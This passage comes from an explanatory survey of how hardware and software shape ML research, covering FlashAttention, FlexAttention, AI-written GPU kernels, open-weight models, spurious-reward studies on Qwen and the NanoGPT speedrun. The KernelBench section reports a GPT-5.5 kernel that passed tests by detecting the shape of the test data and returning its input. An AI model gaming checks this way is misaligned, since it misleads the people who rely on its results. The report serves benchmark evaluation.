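Her main example is neural networks. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks were not widely accepted until the 2010s. Ordinary processors were bad at large matrix multiplications, a problem solved by GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games. In 2012 a group at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Software was also an obstacle, because Lisp and Prolog, the favourite languages of AI researchers until the mid-1990s, suited systems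 based on logical rules much better than they suited neural networks.

The history is suggestive, but larger collections of labelled images also appeared in the 2000s, and it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to their earlier absence. The cheque reader based on SN shows that small networks were already useful on the hardware of the time. Hooker acknowledges that it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her main recent example, capsule networks, comes from Barham and Isard, so her essay adds little independent evidence about them.

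Her economic argument is stronger. A new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars, takes two or three years to develop, and pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Designers therefore build for operations that are already popular. When Hooker was writing, for example, researchers could remove many individual parameters from a network with little loss of accuracy, but most chips and kernels could not run the resulting network any faster. She expected specialized chips to widen the gap between favoured and neglected ideas. She also expected new chips to remain expensive to develop, but thought that programmers had neglected efficiency and could still make many easy gains in software. Better software might therefore address her worry by making a slow idea fast on existing chips.

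### FlashAttention: the same result with less memory traffic

This happened to attention, the central operation of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with every token's key to get a score for each pair. The softmax operation turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

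Each layer of a model runs many copies of the attention operation, called heads, side by side. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each head has 67 million scores, which take up 134 megabytes as 16-bit numbers. The standard method writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights and reads those back too, moving over 500 megabytes per head. Researchers had proposed many approximations that needed less arithmetic, but many were no faster in practice because the researchers had ignored the time spent moving data.

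FlashAttention computes exact attention without storing the full matrix of scores. It splits the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for on-chip memory, a technique called tiling. The kernel loads a block of each, computes their scores, uses them and then discards them.

The obstacle is the softmax, because no weight is final until the program has processed every score. To get a weight, the program raises *e* to the power of the score and divides by the sum of these powers over all the tokens. Before that, it subtracts the largest score from every score, because the powers could otherwise become too big for the computer to represent. A running softmax solves this by keeping a provisional answer and correcting it whenever a larger score turns up.

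Suppose one query has scores of 1, 3, 4 and 2, the corresponding values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the scores arrive in two blocks of two. The example uses powers of 2 instead of *e* to keep the numbers simple.

| | Largest score so far | Sum of powers | Sum of powers × values |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | 3 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 |
| The same, corrected for the new largest score | 4 | 0.625 | 11.25 |
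| After the second block | 4 | 0.625 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.875 | 11.25 + 30 + 10 = 51.25 |

The largest score has risen by 1, so the program halves both old sums before adding the new block. The output is 51.25 / 1.875 = 27.33. Computing everything at once gives the powers 2, 8, 16 and 4 and an output of 820 / 30, which is also 27.33. The program only has to store the largest score and the two sums for each query, however long the text is.

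The backward pass needs the attention weights again. FlashAttention stores only the largest score and the sum of powers for each query and recomputes the weights from them, block by block. This takes extra arithmetic but is faster than fetching the weights from main memory. Dao and colleagues timed both methods on an A100 with sequences of 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic, moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

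FlashAttention sped up existing experiments. Training a small version of the language model GPT-2 took 2.7 days, down from 4.7 days with the best existing code. It also made new experiments possible. In the Path-X test, a model receives an image one pixel at a time, as a sequence of 16,000 tokens, and has to decide whether a path connects two points in it. Earlier Transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than guessing. With FlashAttention, a Transformer answered 61.4 percent of these yes-or-no questions correctly, which is better than guessing but not impressive.

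Software can therefore make infeasible experiments feasible without a new chip, but it can take years to arrive. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *KernelBench* that FlashAttention came five years after the Transformer, and that adapting it to NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs took two years from their release. Attention is one of the most popular operations in the field, so an unpopular one could go without an efficient implementation indefinitely.

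### Writing variants without expert GPU code

FlashAttention also put new variants of attention at a disadvantage. Dao and colleagues wrote it in CUDA, NVIDIA's low-level language for GPUs, and acknowledged that each new version of attention would need its own kernel. A researcher who wanted to change the attention scores slightly had to write that kernel or go back to the slow method. In *Flex Attention*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2024) call this a "software lottery".

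Several tools have made kernels easier to write. In Triton, a language that resembles Python, the programmer describes what happens to a block of numbers, and the compiler divides the work among threads. The programmer still has to choose the blocks and understand the algorithm. PyTorch's *torch.compile* requires less from the programmer. It records the operations in ordinary PyTorch code, identifies those it can fuse, and generates Triton kernels for them. This works well for chains of simple operations, such as an addition followed by an activation function. It does not turn standard attention into FlashAttention, because a general compiler would have to derive a different algorithm that fuses two matrix multiplications and replaces the softmax with the running version.

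FlexAttention combines the two approaches. Experts wrote a fast attention kernel in Triton and left a gap between computing the scores and applying the softmax, where most variants differ. The researcher supplies a short PyTorch function that changes a score or rules out a pair of tokens. If each token should attend only to recent ones, the function checks whether the two tokens are within a set distance. If several documents share one training sequence, it checks whether both tokens come from the same document. *torch.compile* translates the function into Triton and inserts it into the gap, along with the code for its gradient. The kernel also skips blocks in which the function rules out every pair.

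Researchers can join such rules with "and" or "or" without writing a separate kernel for each combination. Combinations were a problem for hand-written code. One popular kernel for generating text supported two common modifications separately, but nobody had tuned it for both together, and FlexAttention was 5.4 times faster on the combination.

FlexAttention ran at 0.68 to 1.43 times the speed of the second version of FlashAttention on variants that both supported. It was 5.5 to 8 times as fast as PyTorch's built-in alternative on variants that FlashAttention did not support. Dong and colleagues tested the speed and numerical accuracy of their kernels, but not whether people went on to try more variants. The template also limits what researchers can change. They can adjust the scores in a few lines of code, but they need other tools to replace the softmax itself or build a capsule network.

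### Kernels written by AI

A language model that could write fast kernels would not need a template. Ouyang and colleagues built KernelBench to test whether models can write such kernels. It has 250 tasks in three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a good programmer would fuse, and 50 complete networks. The model is given ordinary PyTorch code and has to produce a faster replacement. The test compares the outputs of the two programs on five random inputs, then times both programs. The usual score is the percentage of tasks on which the new code is both correct and faster than PyTorch.

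The first results, in February 2025, were poor. DeepSeek R1, one of the best models tested, succeeded on 12 percent of the first level, 36 percent of the second and 2 percent of the third. Much of the code was wrong or did not run. CUDA made up only 0.073 percent of one popular collection of code for training language models, so the models had probably been trained on few examples. Letting models retry with error messages and timings raised the best scores on the three levels to 43, 72 and 18 percent.

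Scores rose quickly after that, partly because of faulty tests. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that appeared to compute ReLU 374 times faster than PyTorch. The random test inputs were all between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged, so the kernel passed by detecting the shape of the test data and returning the input. The timing was also unfair to PyTorch, because the test left its fast Tensor Core mode for this type of number switched off, though one line of code turns it on.

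After Zhang and colleagues turned on that mode and added hidden tests with negative, larger and smaller inputs, GPT-5.5's average speed fell from 1.43 times that of PyTorch to 0.88. The unfair baseline had inflated the average more than the cheating had. On the second level, correcting the baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. On the first level, the hidden tests lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17. The models had to write each kernel without running it, so 0.88 understates what they could achieve with ordinary programming tools.

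Agents that can run and time their own code do much better. In *D2K-Bench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to 350 rounds of work on each of 26 difficult kernels for NVIDIA's B200 GPU. The researchers checked the results with automatic tests and by hand, and compared them with kernels by human experts. They measured speed relative to an early AI-written solution, whose speed they set at 1.

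| | Without expert advice | With expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch | 0.056 | |
| Human experts' kernels | 2.33 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |

Without help, GPT-6 Astra wrote kernels that were 15 percent faster than the experts' and almost 50 times faster than plain PyTorch. The speedup over PyTorch is unusually high because Li and colleagues chose tasks on which experts had already found large speedups. The comparison with experts also favours the agents somewhat, because they could tune their code for the exact data sizes tested, while many of the expert kernels come from libraries that must also handle other sizes.

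The advice described the experts' designs in words, without their code. For one task, which repeatedly updates a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, it explained how to do most of the computation on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices instead. All five models wrote faster kernels with such advice, so finding the right design was still part of the difficulty.

Two other studies from July 2026 support the same conclusion. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, entered a kernel-writing contest and found that agents given directions by experts beat agents working alone. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six coding agents on 30 operations from a company's real workload. The best reached about 10 percent of the chip's theoretical maximum speed, mainly because the agents lacked specialist knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's result in October was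 considerably better, and Google has already used kernels written by its AlphaEvolve system to train its own models.

### Are unusual operations still penalized?

Making a new layer run fast takes much less human time than it did in 2018, when it could take days or weeks of engineering. Many variants of attention now take a few lines of code, and a strong AI agent can write a good kernel for many other operations. Engineers at the Swiss supercomputing centre wrote a custom kernel for xIELU, and researchers without such support could now give that kind of job to an agent.

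There is less evidence that agents can write fast kernels for new operations. Li and colleagues chose tasks for which experts had already written fast kernels, and the agents may have learned from similar code during training. A new operation has no such code to learn from. Researchers can check a new kernel's results against a slow PyTorch version, but the fake ReLU kernel passed that kind of check. In an experiment, a kernel that is wrong only for some inputs could make a good idea look bad, just as a wrong gradient could.

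Part of the penalty is built into the chip, and better code cannot remove it. According to *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026), each processing unit of a B200 can do 8,192 matrix-multiplication operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, a ratio of 512 to 1. A common size of attention head has 128 numbers in each query, key and value, so each score requires 512 matrix-multiplication operations and one exponential. The exponentials therefore take as long as all the matrix multiplications, unless programmers find a faster way to compute them.

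Many skilled people are working on this problem because attention is popular. A new idea that depends on exponentials, or on many tiny matrices, has the same disadvantage and far fewer people to help. Hooker's argument therefore still holds for hardware, but the software barrier that Barham and Isard described is much lower. To test how much lower, researchers could have a current agent write a kernel for their capsule layer and compare its speed with that of an ordinary convolution.

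## Open model weights: Pythia, Llama and their successors

Faster kernels shorten every training step, but most researchers still can't afford enough steps to train a language model from scratch. Many experiments can instead start from a model with open weights, whose developer has published the trained parameters for download. Anyone with a large enough computer can then run the model, inspect its internals or train it further.

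### Pretraining and fine-tuning in numbers

A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it computes gradients for the intermediate results as well as the parameters.

Pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text, might train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. At about 6 operations per parameter per token, that takes 8.4 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷, or 200,000 times fewer. If an A100 GPU sustains 150 trillion operations a second, about half its maximum, pretraining would take it almost 18 years and fine-tuning 47 minutes. A student with one such GPU could fine-tune the model 200 times in a week.

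Only experiments that keep the published model's design benefit from this saving, so tests like the xIELU comparison do not. Open weights therefore probably lead researchers to work less on new designs and more on questions about existing ones.

### What closed models rule out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through a programming interface, which lets a researcher's program send text and get text back. This is enough to test how well a model answers questions, but many experiments need more than the text a model returns.

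| Experiment | What it requires | Possible through an interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Changing the parameters | Sometimes, with the company's method |
| Interpretability | Reading and altering the numbers inside the network | No |
| Distillation | The model's probabilities for every possible next token | Partly, using its text |
| Merging | The parameters of two or more models | No |
| Reinforcement learning on a base model | A model fresh from pretraining, and control of the training method | Rarely |

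In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. If the larger model gives "cat" a probability of 60 percent and "dog" 30 percent, these numbers contain more information than the word "cat" alone. Merging combines models without any training. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the original model, and fine-tuning changes it to 0.70 in a version for mathematics and 0.40 in a version for French. Averaging the two versions gives 0.55. Doing this for every parameter sometimes produces a model with both skills, but usually only if the versions were fine-tuned from the same model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

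### Fine-tuning with less memory

Full fine-tuning needs far less computation than pretraining, but about as much memory. Training with Adam, a widely used optimizer, requires storing four numbers for each parameter: its value, its gradient, and running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient. At four bytes per number, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes, more than the largest A100 GPU has. Intermediate results take additional memory.

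Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by freezing the original parameters. For each matrix *W*, it learns a correction *BA*, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021). A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million parameters. With a rank of 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, so together they have 65,536 parameters, 1/256 as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the researcher can add *BA* to *W*, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

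The optimizer now needs gradients and averages only for *A* and *B*. In the example, the frozen model takes 28 gigabytes and the rest takes very little. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft reduced the memory for fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Each fine-tuned version took up 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes, so a hundred experiments could share one copy of the model.

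Training time fell by only about 25 percent, because the whole model still has to run forwards and pass gradients back to the adapters. LoRA therefore helps more with limited GPU memory than with limited time. It seems to reduce quality little, if at all. On a standard set of language tests, the RoBERTa model averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. But a low-rank correction can't represent every possible change, and a task very different from the pretraining data may need a higher rank.

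### Llama and the $600 Alpaca

Meta released the Llama models to researchers in February 2023. The models could continue a text, but Meta had not trained them to follow instructions. Within weeks, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford added this ability in *Alpaca*. They write that academic research on instruction-following models had been difficult because no easily accessible model was nearly as capable as the closed ones.

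They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama on these examples took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. At that price, about $4 per GPU-hour, the pretraining in the example above would cost over $600,000. The reported $600 leaves out salaries and Meta's spending on pretraining, but a group that downloads Llama doesn't have to pay for the pretraining.

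Five student authors judged a blind comparison in which Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89. Alpaca made plenty of mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Still, the recipe let other university groups train and study this kind of model themselves, a gain on the extensive margin.

Alpaca also depended on text generated by a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited using that text to develop competing models, and Llama's licence prohibited commercial use, so the Stanford group restricted Alpaca to academic research.

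### Pythia and the study of training itself

To study how a model learns, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of its parameters saved during training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published a suite of models for this purpose. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a public collection of English text, then trained all eight again on a version without near-duplicates.

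Each of the 16 Pythia models comes with 154 checkpoints. None of the earlier suites that Biderman and colleagues examined had more than 30 for every model. All the Pythia models received their training data in the same order, so a researcher can look up exactly which data a model had trained on by any checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues kept the design consistent across sizes even where they expected this to hurt performance. Reproducing the 12-billion-parameter model alone would take 2.2 × 10²² operations, or about four and a half years on the A100 in the example.

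*Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling* tested whether a model is more likely to memorize a passage if it appears late in training, and found that its position made no difference. Another experiment in the paper resumed training from checkpoints saved 93 or 79 percent of the way through, with most masculine pronouns in the remaining data changed to feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on a targeted test.

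In a third experiment, models answered questions better when the relevant terms were common in the training data, but this pattern appeared only after 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and mostly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Someone with only the final models could have found the pattern but not when it began.

Researchers still use Pythia, but it is dated. Its largest model does no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), another non-profit, has continued Pythia's approach with its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release that covers every stage of the model's development and lets users trace it back to its training data.

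At the end of November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five smaller models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints. Their context window is 64,000 tokens. By the rule above, pretraining the largest took about 8.2 × 10²² operations, almost the same as the example with 7 billion parameters. Ai2 used 128 NVIDIA B300 GPUs for about a week, or 21,500 GPU-hours, while the example needed 156,000 GPU-hours on A100s. Pretraining the smallest took a day on eight GPUs, which many university groups could afford. More people can therefore run experiments on models of this size, even when the experiments require pretraining from scratch.

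### Powerful models that are only partly open

The strongest open models come with much less information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a test's questions were in a model's training data. Even so, Mozilla estimates that these models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, estimates a gap of two to five months, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

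Many open models are also too large for most laboratories. The largest Chinese open model released in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 70 of the largest A100s. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1 percent. AI agents that do research also use small models. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) reports that most of the agents' experiments used open-weight models of at most 14 billion parameters.

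### How many papers build on open weights?

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, searched over half a million scientific papers for signs that researchers had used a large pretrained model, not just mentioned one. They estimate that 60,500 papers in 2023 used such a model unmodified and another 20,700 customized one, for example by fine-tuning. Since 2019, 78 percent of the models scientists adopted have been open. Researchers customized open models in 40 percent of cases and closed ones in 18 percent.

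The difference is consistent with the claim that open weights allow more kinds of experiment, but doesn't prove the claim, because someone who plans to customize a model will choose an open one. Use of closed models also grew faster from 2020 through 2023, by 423 percent a year compared with 24 percent for open models.

Newer figures cover only language models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identified 157,446 papers that used one between January 2023 and June 2026. In 2026, open-weight models appeared in 44 percent of the papers that used a single model family and in 87 percent of those that used several. (A family is a set of related models from one developer, such as Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.)

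Google released the language model BERT in 2018. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that the number of NeurIPS conference papers studying BERT and related models more than tripled from 2019 to 2021, to 65, or about 3 percent of the conference's papers. But BERT was also new and performed well, so open access may not explain all of this growth, and some of these researchers would otherwise have studied another model. Open access to genetically engineered mice in biology allows a better comparison.

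### A training method that worked on Qwen

Because anyone can download open-weight models, many researchers study the same one. Dunivin found Qwen in 62 percent of the 2026 papers that used several model families, and in half of the single-family papers that used open weights. Sharing a model makes results easier to compare, but readers can mistake a finding about Qwen for a finding about language models in general.

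In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Normally an answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. They replaced this reward with worse and worse ones and measured the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
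| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, like a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones, even though random rewards contain no information about mathematics. On Llama and OLMo 2 models, random and wrong rewards did little or made the results worse. Shao and colleagues also re-tested two published methods that train with little or no information about the right answers. Both worked well on Qwen but often failed on other model families.

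The explanation in *Spurious Rewards* starts with this Qwen model's tendency to write Python code while solving a problem, though it can't run the code. Before training, 65 percent of its answers included code. Those answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90 percent. The 2026 version of the paper attributes this increase to clipping, a limit on how much each update can change the model. In its analysis, clipping favours whatever the model already does often.

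But the habit of using code can't account for the whole gain. If every answer had used code and the accuracy of such answers had stayed at 60.9 percent, the overall score would have risen from 49.4 to 60.9, a gain of 11.5 points rather than the actual 21.4. Either the code answers also became more accurate or something else contributed.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60 percent in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Spurious rewards also helped much less on a 2025 competition whose problems were newer than the models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation and argues that accurate models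 benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

Published checkpoints made a sharper test possible. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pretraining and a later one trained on 5 billion more tokens of higher-quality and task-focused text. Both were then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, so answer quality could not explain the difference in their gains. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points.

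Since the problems were newly generated, memorized tests can't fully explain the results either. What a model has learned before reinforcement learning evidently matters, and it can differ within a family as well as between families. But luck strongly affects the averages. In the group of 16 runs with an average gain of 4.5 points, one run rose from 13.5 to 80 percent and accounted for more than nine tenths of the total gain, while the other fifteen barely improved on average.

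### Testing on several families

Shao and colleagues recommend testing new training methods on several model families, which would have exposed the weakness of the two methods they re-tested. Such tests still need little compute. At 47 minutes a run, fine-tuning three families with five random seeds each would take about twelve hours on one A100, though reinforcement learning takes longer because the model also has to generate the answers.

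Some researchers already repeat their experiments on a second model family. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studied how models learn about categories by adding an invented taxonomy to the training data of a Pythia model, starting from a checkpoint about a third of the way through training. It then repeated the experiment on two OLMo 2 models to see whether the findings were specific to Pythia. By Dunivin's count, the share of papers that use several model families rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 64 percent in 2026. Many of these papers probably compare finished models on a test, so the figure doesn't show how often researchers replicate a training method.

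When a method works on Qwen but fails on Llama, the reason can be hard to identify. The method may depend on something peculiar to Qwen, or the researcher may have tuned the learning rate for Qwen and used it unchanged on Llama. Models with different names may also share a starting point. Hugging Face counts more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, and most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in early 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. If two models share a starting point, getting the same result on both is weaker evidence that the result generalizes.

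A check that takes less compute is to train the same model with random rewards as well, which the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a new reward that raised the MATH-500 score by 22 points would look impressive, but it would have beaten random rewards by less than one point.

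## Shared testbeds and cheap tuning: the NanoGPT speedrun

Open weights help little with experiments that change a model's design or pretraining. Researchers can make such experiments affordable with a testbed, a small, fixed training task on which they compare ideas before trying them at scale. A well-documented example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the machine learning researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024.

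### A race to a fixed loss

Contestants compete to set the record for the shortest time to train a language model on eight H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 or lower on a held-out part of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. At that loss, it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had reproduced the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes. His result supplied the speedrun's target, starting code and first record. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) forbid changes to the training and test text, but contestants can change almost anything else, including the model's design. They publish their code, so everyone can start from the current record.

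The table shows some of the changes that brought the time down. Those in the first five rows date from 2024.

| Change | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate and a newer way to encode word order | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43 |
| Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26 |
| Squared ReLU and three other design changes | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47 |
| New version of PyTorch | 13.1 min | 12.0 min | 1.09 |
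| FlexAttention | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 1.43 |
| Extra parameters for pairs of neighbouring tokens | 104.9 s | 99.3 s | 1.06 |
| A bundle of changes, including more 8-bit arithmetic | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.69 |
| Hints from a lookup table | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 5.95 |

The record fell below three minutes in January 2025 and reached 1.43 minutes in March 2026. By then 36 people had set 77 records, according to METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing methods made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the speedrun added a factor of 1.6. Most of the progress therefore came from combining existing methods. Some of the inventions also built on earlier work, such as the extra parameters for token pairs,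 which combine a technique from 2017 with ideas from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

METR also graded how obvious each idea was, with help from an AI coding tool. Shallow and moderate changes, such as switching to FlexAttention, accounted for a 21-fold speedup out of the total 31-fold, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ideas. The grades are subjective, but they fit the table, where a software upgrade produced a larger speedup than many clever designs.

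The latest jump, in October 2026, came from a different kind of change, giving the model hints about the next token. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, used the computer's idle CPUs to build a table from 37 billion tokens, listing which tokens follow each short sequence. If a passage ends with "do we not", the table might list "bleed", from *The Merchant of Venice*. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On rare passages like this one, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record-setting model had a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the overall gain came from more common phrases.

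This is a clever way to win the contest, but it changes what the record measures. Earlier records mostly showed how quickly a network could learn, while much of this speedup comes from looking text up. The network in the current code may have little left to learn by itself, so a new activation function would make less difference there than elsewhere. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach values the speedrun because every record is fully documented, but also warns of benchmark hacking, meaning changes that improve the score but not the underlying method.

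### What a shared baseline saves

A three-minute run on eight GPUs uses 0.4 GPU-hours, compared with about 960 for one of Huang and Schlag's main runs. In January 2026 Karpathy paid about $24 an hour for eight H100s, according to figures in a post quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. At that price, the original 45-minute run costs $18 and a three-minute run $1.20. Preparation adds to the cost. For example, compiling the code for the first time took about five minutes in early 2025, which did not count towards the record. Even so, someone without access to a computing cluster can test a pretraining idea for a few dollars.

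The shared code also saves people time. A contestant with an idea for a new optimizer can swap it in and run the rest of the code unchanged, without having to collect text, write a training program or build a model for comparison.

The shared baseline also makes the result easier to trust. A researcher who proposes an optimizer usually runs the comparison too, and has little incentive to tune the old optimizer, usually a version of Adam called AdamW, as carefully as the new one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined an AdamW training recipe from the GPT-3 paper that several optimizer papers had used as a baseline. Improving only the learning rate made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than well-tuned AdamW.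 In the speedrun, a new entry has to beat the fastest code that dozens of competitors have produced.

Contestants also have to show that they did not reach the target by luck. The rules require enough runs to establish, at a significance level of 1 percent, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. Suppose five runs end with losses of 3.276, 3.277, 3.278, 3.279 and 3.280. All of them meet the target, but if the true average were exactly 3.28, five runs would do this well about 2.4 percent of the time, which is above the 1 percent limit. Ten runs with the same average and spread would pass, at about 0.2 percent.

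This test applies to the whole program, so when a record bundles six changes, nobody can tell from the time alone which of them helped. The records also leave out ideas that failed, so the next person may try them again. People who share a baseline also share its bugs. For months, the compiled code ignored one of its settings, until one of several AI agents that have entered the speedrun discovered the problem.

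### Muon, from the speedrun to Kimi K2

Muon, which Jordan introduced to the speedrun with Jeremy Bernstein in October 2024, is the most widely adopted idea to come out of it. Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which turn one list of numbers into another. Adam scales each number in a matrix's update separately, while Muon accounts for the effect of the update as a whole.

Suppose the gradient suggests an update with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), ignoring its sign. This update changes the output by (9, 9) for an input of (1, 1), but by only (1, −1), a ninth as much, for an input of (1, −1). Adam's first step scales all four numbers to the same size, which gives rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so the output for (1, −1) no longer changes at all. Muon is designed to produce rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which change the output equally strongly for both inputs. The hope is that the weak directions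 also contain something worth learning, which the strong ones would otherwise obscure.

The standard way to find such an update, singular value decomposition, would be too slow to repeat at every step. Muon uses an approximation that needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast. It first shrinks the update so that no effect is stronger than 1, then applies a formula five times, each time turning an effect of strength *s* into 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. In the example, the strengths start at 0.99 and 0.11. After one round they are 0.71 and 0.37, and after five they are 0.70 and 0.75. Jordan and his collaborators found in experiments that the result didn't need to be exact. They had developed much of the method in an earlier speedrun on small images.

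Jordan estimated that models in the speedrun learned about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon as with Adam, and that Muon used less memory and added less than 2 percent to the running time. People could test Muon there in under half an hour, and within a year developers were using it to train models thousands of times larger. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with a variant called MuonClip. METR also lists GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, among those trained with Muon.

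### Tuning without full-length runs

Even with a good testbed, each new component needs its own settings. Trying 81 combinations of settings at full length costs 81 full runs. Successive halving reduces this by giving every combination a short trial and spending more only on the best. Despite the name, researchers often keep the best third in each round. If a full run costs 81 units, the schedule looks like this:

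| Settings still in the running | Units for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, about one sixteenth of the 6,561 needed for 81 full runs. Continuing each surviving run from its last checkpoint, instead of restarting it, lowers the total to 297.

A method that starts slowly can be eliminated before it catches up. xIELU's early lag behind SwiGLU lasted the equivalent of 13 units out of 81, so the trials of 1, 3 and 9 units would all have ranked it lower if they had been the early parts of long runs. Wen and colleagues saw the same problem with optimizers and recommend comparing only finished runs. Training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, and during this phase the loss curves of two optimizers can cross, sometimes more than once. The 297-unit version uses less compute than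 giving each trial its own complete, short schedule, but it is therefore more likely to eliminate a slow starter.

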